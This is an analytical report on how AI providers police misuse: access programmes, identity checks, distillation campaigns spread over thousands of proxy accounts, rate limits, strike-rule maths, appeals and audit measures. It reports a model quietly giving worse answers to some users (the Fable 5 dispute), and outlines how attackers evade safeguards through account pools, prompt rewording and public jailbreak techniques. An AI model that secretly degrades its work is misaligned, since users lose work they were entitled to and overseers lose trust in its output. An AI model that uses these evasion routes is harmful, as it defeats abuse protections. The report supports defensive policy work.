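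The checks continue after approval because approved accounts are worth stealing. OpenAI ties each approval to a particular person or service, project, model and product. An administrator must turn on the extra access, and customers may not pass it on to their own users. Individuals in the programme must log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that a thief would also have to steal. GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered. Network addresses work well for listing permitted senders, though they are a poor basis for bans. If the attackers in Anthropic's report had stolen an API key restricted in this way, they could not have used it from their own machines.

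OpenAI offers biology researchers several routes to access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general models and asks for a verifiable identity, an affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The customer must appoint someone to watch for insider threats and report any misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lets select institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, though OpenAI still blocks help with weapons. GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of life sciences models, has a Discovery tier for everyday research and a more capable Research tier. Approval for the Discovery tier doesn't include the Research tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

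Anthropic argues in its September report that trusted programmes are the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities. In one case from the report, a researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of animal venoms and design new painkillers from it. The same atlas could help someone design paralysing agents. Anthropic's classifier allowed the work because the company built it to stop novices from making known weapons.

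The case is good evidence that a classifier cannot determine a scientist's intentions, but weaker evidence that checking credentials would help. The researcher appears to have belonged to a real state-supported programme, and Anthropic banned the account for evading its restrictions on certain countries. A review of qualifications would have confirmed that this was a scientist with a stated medical purpose. To refuse such an applicant, the provider also has to judge the government that supports the laboratory.

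### Identity checks at Anthropic

Anthropic verifies identity for access to certain capabilities and during routine checks on its platform. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users must provide a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Copies, student cards and driving licences stored on a phone don't count. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that the company hadn't specified which uses would lead to a check. According to the September report, signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, can lead to one, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail it.

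### Privacy, exclusion and independent researchers

People ask AI models about their health, their debts and their marriages, and an identity check makes it possible to connect those conversations to a passport. Anthropic says that Persona, an outside verification company, collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them. It also says it doesn't train models on them. This separation helps protect the documents if someone breaks into Anthropic's systems, but it does little against a court order, and Anthropic says it will respond to valid legal demands.

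A provider could store less data, because to enforce a ban it only has to know whether it has banned a document's holder before. The verification company could give the provider a code that is always the same for one person, so that a thief who stole the code would not get a picture of anyone's passport. The company could delete the images once the time for an appeal had passed.

Identity checks also exclude honest people who have no valid photo document or who live in a country the provider doesn't serve. Access programmes go further and favour large institutions. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* reported that OpenAI first limited the model to vetted business customers in the United States. In June, Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI had opened it to eligible organisations worldwide,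 including those without an enterprise account. The model's academic plan is still limited to laboratories at American universities.

Reviews are usually defended on the grounds that people who fail them can still use the ordinary model. That is a fair answer for most users, but it is less convincing for a hospital's only security engineer, who has to defend against criminals who don't apply for permission. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some biology researchers. Reviewers could also wrongly refuse many people. If 20,000 people applied, 20 of them criminals, and reviewers refused 90% of the criminals and 5% of the honest applicants, they would keep out 18 criminals and 999 honest applicants.

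Independent researchers need different things depending on what they test. Those looking for flaws in software need a model that refuses less, and as individuals they can apply for Blue but not Red. Those testing a model's safeguards have to test the ordinary version, because a version with fewer safeguards can't show whether the usual ones hold. They mainly need an assurance that the provider won't ban them for trying.

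OpenAI offers researchers free API credits, but its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* reminds safety researchers that the usage policies still apply to them, and refers anyone who thinks their research led to a ban to the ordinary appeal process. Marking testers' requests, as bug bounties do, would help the provider tell testers from attackers, but the provider would have to register the testers first and limit what they may test, or attackers would use the marker too.

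### Distillation campaigns

The largest known efforts to hide one operator behind many accounts have been distillation campaigns, in which a company queries a competitor's model on a massive scale and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation is an ordinary technique, and the Frontier Model Forum's February briefing *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes adversarial when someone does it covertly and without permission. The Forum's safety concern is that the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards.

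A single request is weak evidence of a campaign. The Forum lists the common methods, which include asking a model to explain its reasoning, criticise a chain of reasoning, grade other models' answers and generate training examples. Honest developers do all of these things too. The stronger evidence is the volume of requests and the coordination between accounts, so the provider has to link the accounts before it can be sure a campaign exists.

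Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of such campaigns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same day as the Forum's briefing. The September report described new campaigns and gave much larger numbers.

| Operator named by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
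| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 used in one 10-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not reported |

The 151 million exchanges are therefore Alibaba's alone, more than nine times the February total for three companies. They average about 1.6 million a day, which is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. But all of these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the developers it names and supports the export controls that, in its view, the findings justify. It says that industry partners corroborated some of the February attributions, but it doesn't name the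 partners.

Per-account limits would have missed part of this traffic. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. Spread evenly over the 5,380 accounts in its proxy network, that is under six per account per day, fewer than many ordinary users send. Alibaba's accounts were busier, at roughly 850 exchanges each on the peak day, but a business running an automated tool can easily reach that number.

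Some of Anthropic's signals help show which accounts belong together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests with coordinated timing. Variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts also suggest a single source.

The second question is who is behind the group. Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers through metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic combined metadata with timing that matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. This switch is weak evidence by itself, since any distiller would want the newest model, but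 the metadata ties the traffic to one company.

Shared addresses or cards may show only that two accounts have the same reseller, which may serve many clients. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To identify the client, investigators have to search the traffic itself for templates and metadata that belong to one organisation.

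Anthropic says it tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. An investigator who knows the whole group can ban every account at once, before the operator learns from the first few bans which accounts the provider has noticed. The method has limits, since traffic quickly moved to Alibaba's second pool when Anthropic banned the first.

Several of the responses are meant to make replacement accounts less valuable. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, so the transcripts are less useful for training another model. Anthropic also blocks requests that it confidently links to a campaign. It reports that Zhipu gave up on Fable 5's cyber abilities because of the model's safeguards and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American model, which Zhipu's staff judged less well protected.

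Other companies see different parts of the same networks. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in April that they would share information about such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that industry defences are necessary but insufficient and calls for government intervention.

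These campaigns also affect innocent people. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model, but their requests, some containing live passwords, were going to Anthropic. Companies whose access keys the proxy services stole may have their own accounts investigated. Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because operators most often used those routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Genuine students, researchers and small firms therefore face stricter checks.

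## Rate limits, suspensions and bans

When attacks are rare, most flags fall on honest customers, so providers usually start with small, reversible penalties on an account flagged for a harmful request. They reserve bans for cases with stronger evidence.

The cost of a mistake determines how strong the evidence should be. Let P be the probability that a flagged user is an attacker, H the harm that a penalty prevents if so, and C the cost to the user if not. The penalty does more good than harm when P × H is greater than (1 − P) × C, which is the same as

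P > C / (C + H)

If only 9% of flags are right, refusing a flagged request is worthwhile when the attack would do more than about ten times as much damage as the refusal would do to an honest user. This condition is easy to meet in dangerous subjects, but much harder to meet for a ban, which can make someone lose years of saved work or part of their income.

### Eight penalties and the evidence for each

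Nobody can measure H and C precisely, but a provider can still set a standard of evidence for each penalty, perhaps like this:

| Penalty | What the user loses | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed answer | Some time | One request that looks moderately suspicious |
| Refused request | One answer | A high score from an accurate classifier |
| Weaker model | Some quality | The same score, or many recent suspicious requests |
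| Lower limits | The ability to work fast | Unusual volume, or flags on several tasks |
| Temporary suspension | Access for some days | Repeated flags after a warning |
| Ban of a user | The account and perhaps its contents | A person's reading of the conversations |
| Ban of an organisation | Access for everyone in it | Signs that the organisation took part or ignored warnings |
| Referral to the police | Privacy, and possibly liberty | Signs of serious harm to others, which specialists have assessed |

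Delaying a reply is a mild measure because an honest user still gets the answer. OpenAI does this as a first step against users who may be breaking its rules. It holds back the reply while it runs further checks, then either sends the reply or stops the request before any text appears.

Developers now commonly send suspicious requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company rerouted suspicious cyber traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in early 2026, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI checked whole accounts for such traffic, but said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the trusted access programme.

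As of June 2026, OpenAI let GPT-5.6 users choose between waiting for an extra check and retrying with a faster, weaker model, and promised that this control would not switch models without telling them. But an account with many recent cyber or biology requests that looked risky could face the check on every request to the two stronger models, even on unrelated subjects. OpenAI did not say how long this would last, because new risky activity extended it.

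Referral to the police depends on the danger to other people, and using a jailbreak doesn't justify it alone. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Investigators first assess the case against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts. They don't require the user to have named a target, a method and a time, because people planning violence may not mention all three. This flexibility may catch more real threats, but it also gives staff more room to mistake a novelist or someone venting anger for a threat.

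Providers handle child sexual abuse material separately because the law requires them to report it. Anthropic (2026) counts 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for such material from January to June 2026. In 12,614 of them, software had matched a file to a known image, which is much stronger evidence than a classifier flagging a new one.

### OpenAI's rules in November 2026

OpenAI has separate rules for dangerous biology and chemistry, for cyberattacks, and for its accounts in general.

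OpenAI introduced rules with GPT-5 under which it sorts biology and chemistry requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. A business can avoid this by sending a safety identifier for each of its users, so that OpenAI can act against one user instead of the whole organisation.

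When OpenAI has high confidence in a violation, it blocks the identifier, and every later request with that identifier returns an error. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. It also tells customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so a wrongly blocked person has no way to regain access under its rules. A provider that can't reverse a penalty should at least have a person check each case first, but OpenAI's published rule doesn't mention human review.

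The cyber rules are milder than the biology rules. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI temporarily withdraws access to the model. As under the biology rules, this can affect the whole organisation unless the business sends identifiers. If it does, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The suspension lasts seven days, whereas under the biology rules seven days is the warning period. A customer who needs access sooner can contact support.

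OpenAI's general rules cover both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI can send a warning, suspend an account or close it permanently. Its listed reasons for a warning include attempts to get round safeguards, so someone who tries a jailbreak can receive one even if the model refused. For some violations, OpenAI closes the account only if the problem continues after the deadline in the warning. OpenAI says that discussing a sensitive topic doesn't by itself lead to closure. After banning someone for violence or another serious offence, it may close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

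### How Anthropic's and Google's rules differ

Anthropic publishes less about its thresholds. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that the company warns users whose prompts seem to break its policy, and that warnings to API customers depend on violations across the customer's whole account. It doesn't give the number of violations or a deadline. A business that puts Claude in its product can therefore receive a warning because of a few of its users, though Anthropic's optional user codes can help trace them. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold, and a member in good standing can request a review through the login screen.

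Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes how the company responds to abuse of the API for its Gemini models. Google may email the developer to understand the use, then limit access, suspend it, or close the account permanently as a last resort. It says only that it "may take" these steps, so a developer can't be sure of getting an email first. If a project keeps showing suspicious activity, staff may review it by hand, and they can correct the software's classification. Google keeps prompts and answers for 55 days to detect abuse, longer than OpenAI's usual 30.

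Closure can also cover other Google services, so a developer who loses a Gemini account for one bad project could in principle lose the servers that run an unrelated business. In a forum post, *My Google Cloud access has been completely restricted after using Gemini API*, a user reports losing all access to Google Cloud without warning, though nobody outside Google can verify this. Techzine's *Google intervenes in heavy use of Antigravity and Gemini* reports a narrower penalty, in which Google blocked some users of its coding tool, Antigravity, for routing other applications through it, but left their other services alone. Developers complained that the terms didn't clearly forbid such routing.

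OpenAI's rules are therefore the most specific of the three, and a business can plan around them. They are also the only ones with a penalty the company says it can't undo.

### What a rate limit can and cannot do

A rate limit caps how many requests, or how much text, an account can send in a given time. Providers need limits to share out computing power, and the limits also slow down anyone who keeps retrying an exploit.

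A rate limit gives staff time to review a suspicious account before an attack succeeds. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.999^n. If a review takes a day, an attacker who can send 5,000 requests in that day has a 99.3% chance of succeeding before the review is finished, while one who can send only 50 has a 4.9% chance. The limit doesn't fix the exploit, so without a review or a ban, an attacker who sends 50 requests a day will probably still succeed within three weeks.

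A rate limit does little against an exploit that works nearly every time, because the attacker needs only a few requests. It applies to each account separately, so an attacker with 100 accounts limited to 50 requests each still gets 5,000 attempts. A limit low enough to hinder attackers would also annoy programmers whose tools send hundreds of requests an hour.

Limiting flagged requests avoids most of that last problem. If an account has to wait an hour after each flag and a classifier flags half of an attacker's attempts, the attacker can make about 48 attempts a day. An honest user who sends 300 requests a month, with 0.1% wrongly flagged, waits an hour about once every three months.

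### An attacker's chance under a strike rule

A strike rule bans an account after a set number of flags. To work out how well it protects, suppose that each attempt succeeds without a flag with probability p and gets a flag with probability q. Any other attempt neither succeeds nor gets a flag, for instance because the model declines and no classifier flags it.

Uneventful attempts only delay the outcome, so they can be ignored. The probability that the next eventful attempt is flagged is q + (1 − p − q)q + (1 − p − q)²q + …, where successive terms are the probabilities of a flag on the first attempt, the second and so on. This geometric series sums to q/(p + q).

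If the provider bans an account at the k-th flag, the attacker fails with that account only when k flags come before any success. The probability of this is (q/(p + q))^k. An attacker with m accounts fails only if every one of them fails, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (q/(p + q))^(km)

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1% and is detected with probability q = 50%, and the provider bans an account after k = 3 detections. An account then lasts about six attempts and has a 0.6% chance of success, compared with 63% for an account that makes 1,000 attempts without being banned. An attacker with 100 accounts has a 45% chance of at least one success, and with 116 accounts the chance exceeds 50%.

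| p | q | Flags before a ban (k) | One account succeeds | 100 accounts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 1 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 3 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 10 | 2% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 3 | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 3 | 0.06% | 6% |

k and m appear in the formula only as the product km, so banning at the first flag instead of the third has the same effect as cutting the attacker's accounts to a third. Making the exploit ten times less likely to work helps more than either, cutting the attacker's chance of success with 100 accounts from 45% to 6%. The fourth row matters most to providers with weak detectors, because a strike rule can count only the attempts that the classifier flags.

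The formula assumes that each ban is immediate, but a review that takes a day allows many more attempts. It also assumes that the accounts are unrelated, but a provider that can link them may close ten after the third flag on one, which reduces m. Finally, it assumes that p stays the same, but by the time a hundred accounts have tried one exploit, the provider has up to 300 similar flagged prompts, enough for a register entry and a better block. An attacker may therefore have to succeed before the engineers respond.

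The assumption of independent attempts can mislead in the other direction, because a reliable jailbreak tends to keep working once found, so the tenth answer may be almost as easy to get as the second. If each answer required an independent success, the same 100 accounts would have about a 12% chance of two successes and roughly a one in a billion chance of ten, and a project that needs dozens of answers would be hopeless. The formula therefore describes the search for a working prompt better than it describes later use of one.

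### What the same rule costs honest users

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests at random, an honest user who sends 300 requests a month has a 26% chance (1 − 0.999^300) of at least one false flag in a month and a 0.36% chance of three or more.

Among a million such users, a one-flag rule would penalise about 259,000 in a month and a three-flag rule about 3,600. The one-flag rule reduces the chance of success for the attacker with 100 accounts from 45% to 18%, but it penalises more than 70 times as many honest people. Even under the three-flag rule, about 4% of these users would reach the threshold at least once in a year if the provider starts a new count every month. Someone who sends 3,000 requests a month would have a 58% chance of reaching three flags in any given month, which is a reason to set heavy users' thresholds as a share of their requests.

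False flags cluster on people whose honest work resembles an attack. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's cyber classifier has flagged engineers who reviewed how a system stores its passwords, assessed a published flaw in a component they use, or wrote a program that feeds random input to software to find bugs. Attackers study the same flaws with the same tools, and it is often unclear from the request who owns the system. Biologists who work on dangerous viruses have the same difficulty. These people also repeat the work every day, so whatever triggered the first flag is likely to trigger another.

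If 1% of the million users are specialists, the classifier wrongly flags 2% of their requests, and the average false positive rate is still 0.1%, then the rate for everyone else is about 0.08%. A three-flag rule would affect 94% of the specialists in a month, or about 9,400 people, and about 1,900 of the other 990,000 users. The total is three times what the random model predicts for the same average rate, and more than four in five of those affected would be specialists.

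OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that developers and security professionals may be affected while the company adjusts its classifiers. Its main remedy is the approval programme, which helps specialists who know about it and qualify. A provider can also change how it counts flags. Ten flags from one evening's debugging are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so they should count as one strike, and a flag that a reviewer dismisses should be removed from the record.

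### Notice, human review and appeals

A useful suspension notice lets an innocent person spot the mistake without teaching an attacker how the detector works. If the publisher of detective novels suspends a reader, it could write: "We have suspended your account until 12 May because on three days last week you asked for an ending in a way our rules forbid." The notice should also identify the conversations and link to an appeal. It doesn't have to reveal the classifier's score or the words that triggered it.

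Providers often give less than this. OpenAI lets businesses retrieve a record of each enforcement case against one of their users. OpenAI's *Safety* shows that each record has a type, "warning" or "deactivation", and a reason field that may be empty. If the reason is missing, the business can't tell its user why OpenAI acted or judge whether to dispute the decision.

In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes getting a warning for cyber abuse about a day after Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a feature for him that exports account records from his own company's software. His appeal failed, and the reply didn't identify the prompt or the rule. OpenAI responded to the post by promising to pass on his suggestion to improve transparency, but gave no timeline. Only his side of the story is public, and a classifier could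 mistake code that exports account records for data theft. Even if the warning was correct, he had no way to learn what to avoid.

Other reports come from people who lost access altogether. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a paying subscriber says that the notice had no appeal link, that the closure stopped his work, and that his appeal was still unanswered. In *Gemini API*, a Gemini customer says Google suspended the account for breaking unspecified rules and then refused the appeal. Some of these users may have broken the rules, and people with a grievance are more likely to post, so the reports can't show how common wrongful bans are.

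Anthropic's own figures are better evidence that such bans happen. The earlier numbers in this table come from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026), and the newest come from the transparency page where Anthropic also publishes its child safety reports.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
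| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. It may have banned more carelessly or reviewed appeals more generously.

They also can't give the rate of wrongful bans. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of all bans, which is roughly the minimum rate. If the people who didn't appeal had been innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably much nearer 42,000, because an innocent customer has far more reason to appeal than an operator with thousands of disposable accounts. Some innocent people still don't appeal, especially if they had only just signed up.

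Human review before a ban would prevent some of these mistakes. OpenAI says in its post on community safety that trained staff look at flagged accounts in context, including the surrounding conversations and behaviour over time. This would be hard for Anthropic to do for everyone, because at five minutes each, 11.4 million bans would take 950,000 hours, roughly six months of work for 1,000 people. A provider could let software close obvious bulk registrations and have people review accounts with a history of ordinary use, where a mistake does the most damage.

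A longer post on OpenAI's forum, *False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, argues that wrongful bans also help sellers of illicit access. Organised resellers can make an account look consistent, with one region, one device and one card, while real customers travel and change computers. If honest users think official accounts are easily lost, some will move to resellers. The post proposes intermediate steps before a permanent ban and a way to export one's data afterwards. This seems right for long-standing customers, though intermediate steps also give an attacker more attempts, as the k in the formula shows.

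Anthropic already partly meets the second request. Banned users can log in to export their data or delete the account, although the violation may limit what they can export. They also have to log in to appeal, and Anthropic warned in November that replies were taking longer than usual. OpenAI takes appeals through a link in the emailed notice, or through a form if the user can't open the email, and says that asking for a review doesn't guarantee that the account will be restored. If a thief misused the account, the owner should say when the theft happened and what they have done to secure the account.

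### Silent penalties and the Fable 5 dispute

Every visible penalty gives an attacker information. Someone who sees an error after each failed attempt can vary the wording until the error disappears. Providers therefore have a reason to hide some of what they do. Hardly anyone expects a provider to announce that it is investigating an account, and it makes sense for a provider to delay bans so that it can close linked accounts together. Secretly giving a customer worse answers is more serious, because the customer may rely on them.

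At its release on 9 June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 visibly handed cyber and biology requests to a weaker model. When people used it to develop other advanced language models, for example by building the systems that train them, Anthropic instead reduced its effectiveness without telling them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original description of these hidden safeguards. The methods included altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations as it wrote, and adding a small set of specially trained parameters. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

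People who usually disagree with each other quickly criticized the policy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, calling the loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate danger to protect a monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

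Howard's objection is about who should be allowed to do the research, and it would apply equally to an open refusal. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, found the visible cyber and biology filters oversensitive but within Anthropic's rights, and mainly criticized the hidden ones. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, likewise accepted that Anthropic could legitimately refuse to help competitors build such models, but called the secrecy a serious mistake.

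Anthropic gave up the secrecy within 48 hours. Its explanation, which appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), clearly states the case for silent penalties. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which Anthropic said let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company said it had made the wrong trade-off and apologised.

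The argument about probing is sound, but nobody could check the claim about false positives. If a service handled ten million requests a day, 0.03% would be 3,000 requests. The users who sent them wouldn't know anything had happened, so they couldn't complain, and the company would lose its best source of corrections. Every other customer who got a disappointing answer would also have reason to suspect a penalty. The secrecy probably wouldn't have lasted long, because a competent rival could give the same task to another model and compare the results.

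According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), flagged requests in the company's apps now go to its latest Opus model, and the user sees a notice. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a category for the refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. That seems an acceptable drawback of visible safeguards, because a programmer who sees a mistaken refusal can go elsewhere, while one who gets a deliberately bad answer may build on it.

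### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act restricts how secretive a provider can be. The European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* explains that the Act's duty to give reasons applies to hosting services, which store information at their users' request. When such a service suspends or closes an account over content that is illegal or against its terms, it must normally tell the user the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools, and how to contest the decision. The reasons must be as precise as is reasonably possible. A provider may be able to withhold a detection threshold, but an unexplained "policy violation" would be hard to defend.

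Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, have further duties unless they are small companies. They must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and they may not use software alone to decide those complaints. Users can also take the dispute to a certified independent body.

It is less clear how much of this covers an AI model. Storing a private conversation looks like hosting, but the provider doesn't publish the conversation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the law, and doesn't list them. Anthropic also says that it has well under 45 million European users, the threshold for the heaviest duties, but a user's right to be given reasons doesn't depend on that threshold. A business that uses the API would have a weaker claim than a person with a chat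 account, and would probably rely on its contract.

The GDPR may also apply to suspensions and bans, because it gives people rights against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, including in many cases the right to human review. Losing a chatbot for a week probably doesn't qualify, but losing an account that someone depends on for their living might. In the EU, the Digital Services Act may require some referrals to the police, because hosting services must tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

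Independent review works only if the reviewer can see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes with social media platforms, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content in the vast majority of account suspension cases. AI providers could easily have the same problem. If a provider deletes conversations after 30 or 55 days and a user appeals in the fifth month after a ban, nobody can read what led to it. A provider should therefore keep the flagged conversations, with its reasons for the ban, until the time for an appeal has passed, and allow only the people who handle appeals to see them. If a customer has zero data retention, the provider may never have had the conversations, so it would have to ask the customer for them or lift the ban.

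## Measuring whether blocks and bans work

Outside auditors may increasingly ask whether misuse has fallen after a provider has blocked hundreds of exploits and banned millions of accounts. California and New York now require developers of the most capable models to publish safety reports, and according to WIRED an Illinois law will soon require third-party auditors to evaluate these developers' safety practices. An auditor could ask for seven statistics, which the provider can mostly calculate from its register and account records.

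| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first use to detection | Days from the earliest use in stored conversations to the day staff learned of the exploit | Exploits that nobody has found don't count |
| Time from detection to block | Days until a block is live and passes a retest | Staff can stop the clock with a block so narrow that rewording defeats it |
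| Share of recorded exploits that still work | Replay every entry against the current model and blocks | Exploits that no longer work on any model make the share look small |
| Attack success on new variants | Try variants that engineers didn't use to build the block | The result depends on who wrote the variants |
| Wrongful bans | Have people review a random sample of bans | Reviewers may see only the evidence that led to the ban |
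| Appeals upheld | Divide reversed bans by decided appeals | The share rises if staff ban carelessly, and also if they review generously |
| Banned actors who return | Divide the returning people whom staff recognise by the people banned | A provider that can't recognise anyone reports no returns |

### Delays

Suppose readers used ten different exploits against the publisher of detective novels this year. The publisher found six of them, after 2, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 20 days, so its median time to detection is 6.5 days. The other four have gone unnoticed for more than 20 days, so the median for all ten is 15 days. The publisher can't know this yet, but it can recalculate this year's figure if it finds the others later.

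Deleting logs also makes the delay between an exploit's first use and its discovery look shorter. If a provider keeps conversations for 30 days, an exploit that people have used for 90 days will seem at most 30 days old when staff find it.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast attackers work. In its September report, Anthropic describes a criminal group that went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys. Detection within a day would have stopped most of the month-long campaign but come too late for the three-hour breach. An auditor should therefore ask for the delay for each type of harm and the number of harmful answers attackers got before they were blocked.

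### A replay test

Suppose the publisher replays 15 exploits that its register lists as blocked, 20 times each, and none of the 300 trials reveals an ending. If the true success rate were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

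The publisher can claim that the average success rate is probably below about 1%. This may not be low enough, since attackers can retry.

An individual exploit can also work much more often than the average. Each exploit had only 20 trials, and 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. The publisher would need 300 trials of each exploit, or 4,500 in total, to lower that limit to 1% for every exploit.

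The result also covers only the wordings that the testers tried. If 5% of the possible wordings of the crossword trick get past the block every time, testers who try ten random wordings 30 times each have a 60% chance of missing all the ones that work. If they try 300 random wordings once each, that chance is about one in five million. Real test sets are less reliable than these random samples, because variants written by a language model are not a random sample of what attackers will write. Some variants should come from people who don't know how the block works.

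Testers should also run each exploit with the blocks switched off, as the publisher did on model 3.0. If the exploit fails even then, testers can't tell from the trials whether the blocks would stop it.

Finally, the result depends on how accurately the answers are judged. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared its automated graders with human judges on 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as jailbreaks and missed 24% of real jailbreaks. If the publisher's graders missed the same share, 300 apparent failures would be compatible with a true success rate of 1.3%.

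### Wrongful bans and returning attackers

Successful appeals reveal only some wrongful bans, so a random sample of bans gives a better estimate of the error rate. If reviewers checked 500 bans and found ten mistakes, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 3.6%. For a company that bans 11.4 million accounts in six months, as Anthropic did in early 2026, that would mean 228,000 wrongful bans. The provider should sample established accounts separately from bulk registrations, since a single sample would consist mostly of disposable accounts.

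The share of appeals that succeed is hard to interpret by itself. If a provider makes its appeal form difficult to find, perhaps only the people surest of their innocence will use it. The share could then go up while more mistakes go uncorrected.

Counts of returning attackers can make a provider look worse if it is better at linking their accounts. Anthropic found a man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. A provider that banned such accounts one at a time without linking them would report 29 banned people and no returns, while a provider that linked them would report one person and 28 returns.

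A provider can test how well it recognises banned people who return by banning a set of test accounts, asking the testers behind them to sign up again, and counting how many it catches. The result will be too optimistic if the testers try less hard to avoid detection than real attackers do.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Outsiders can't replay the exploits in a company's private register, but they can test techniques that are already public. Timm and colleagues did this for FAR.AI in June and July 2026, using 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document, and the others add a persona, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message to the attack.

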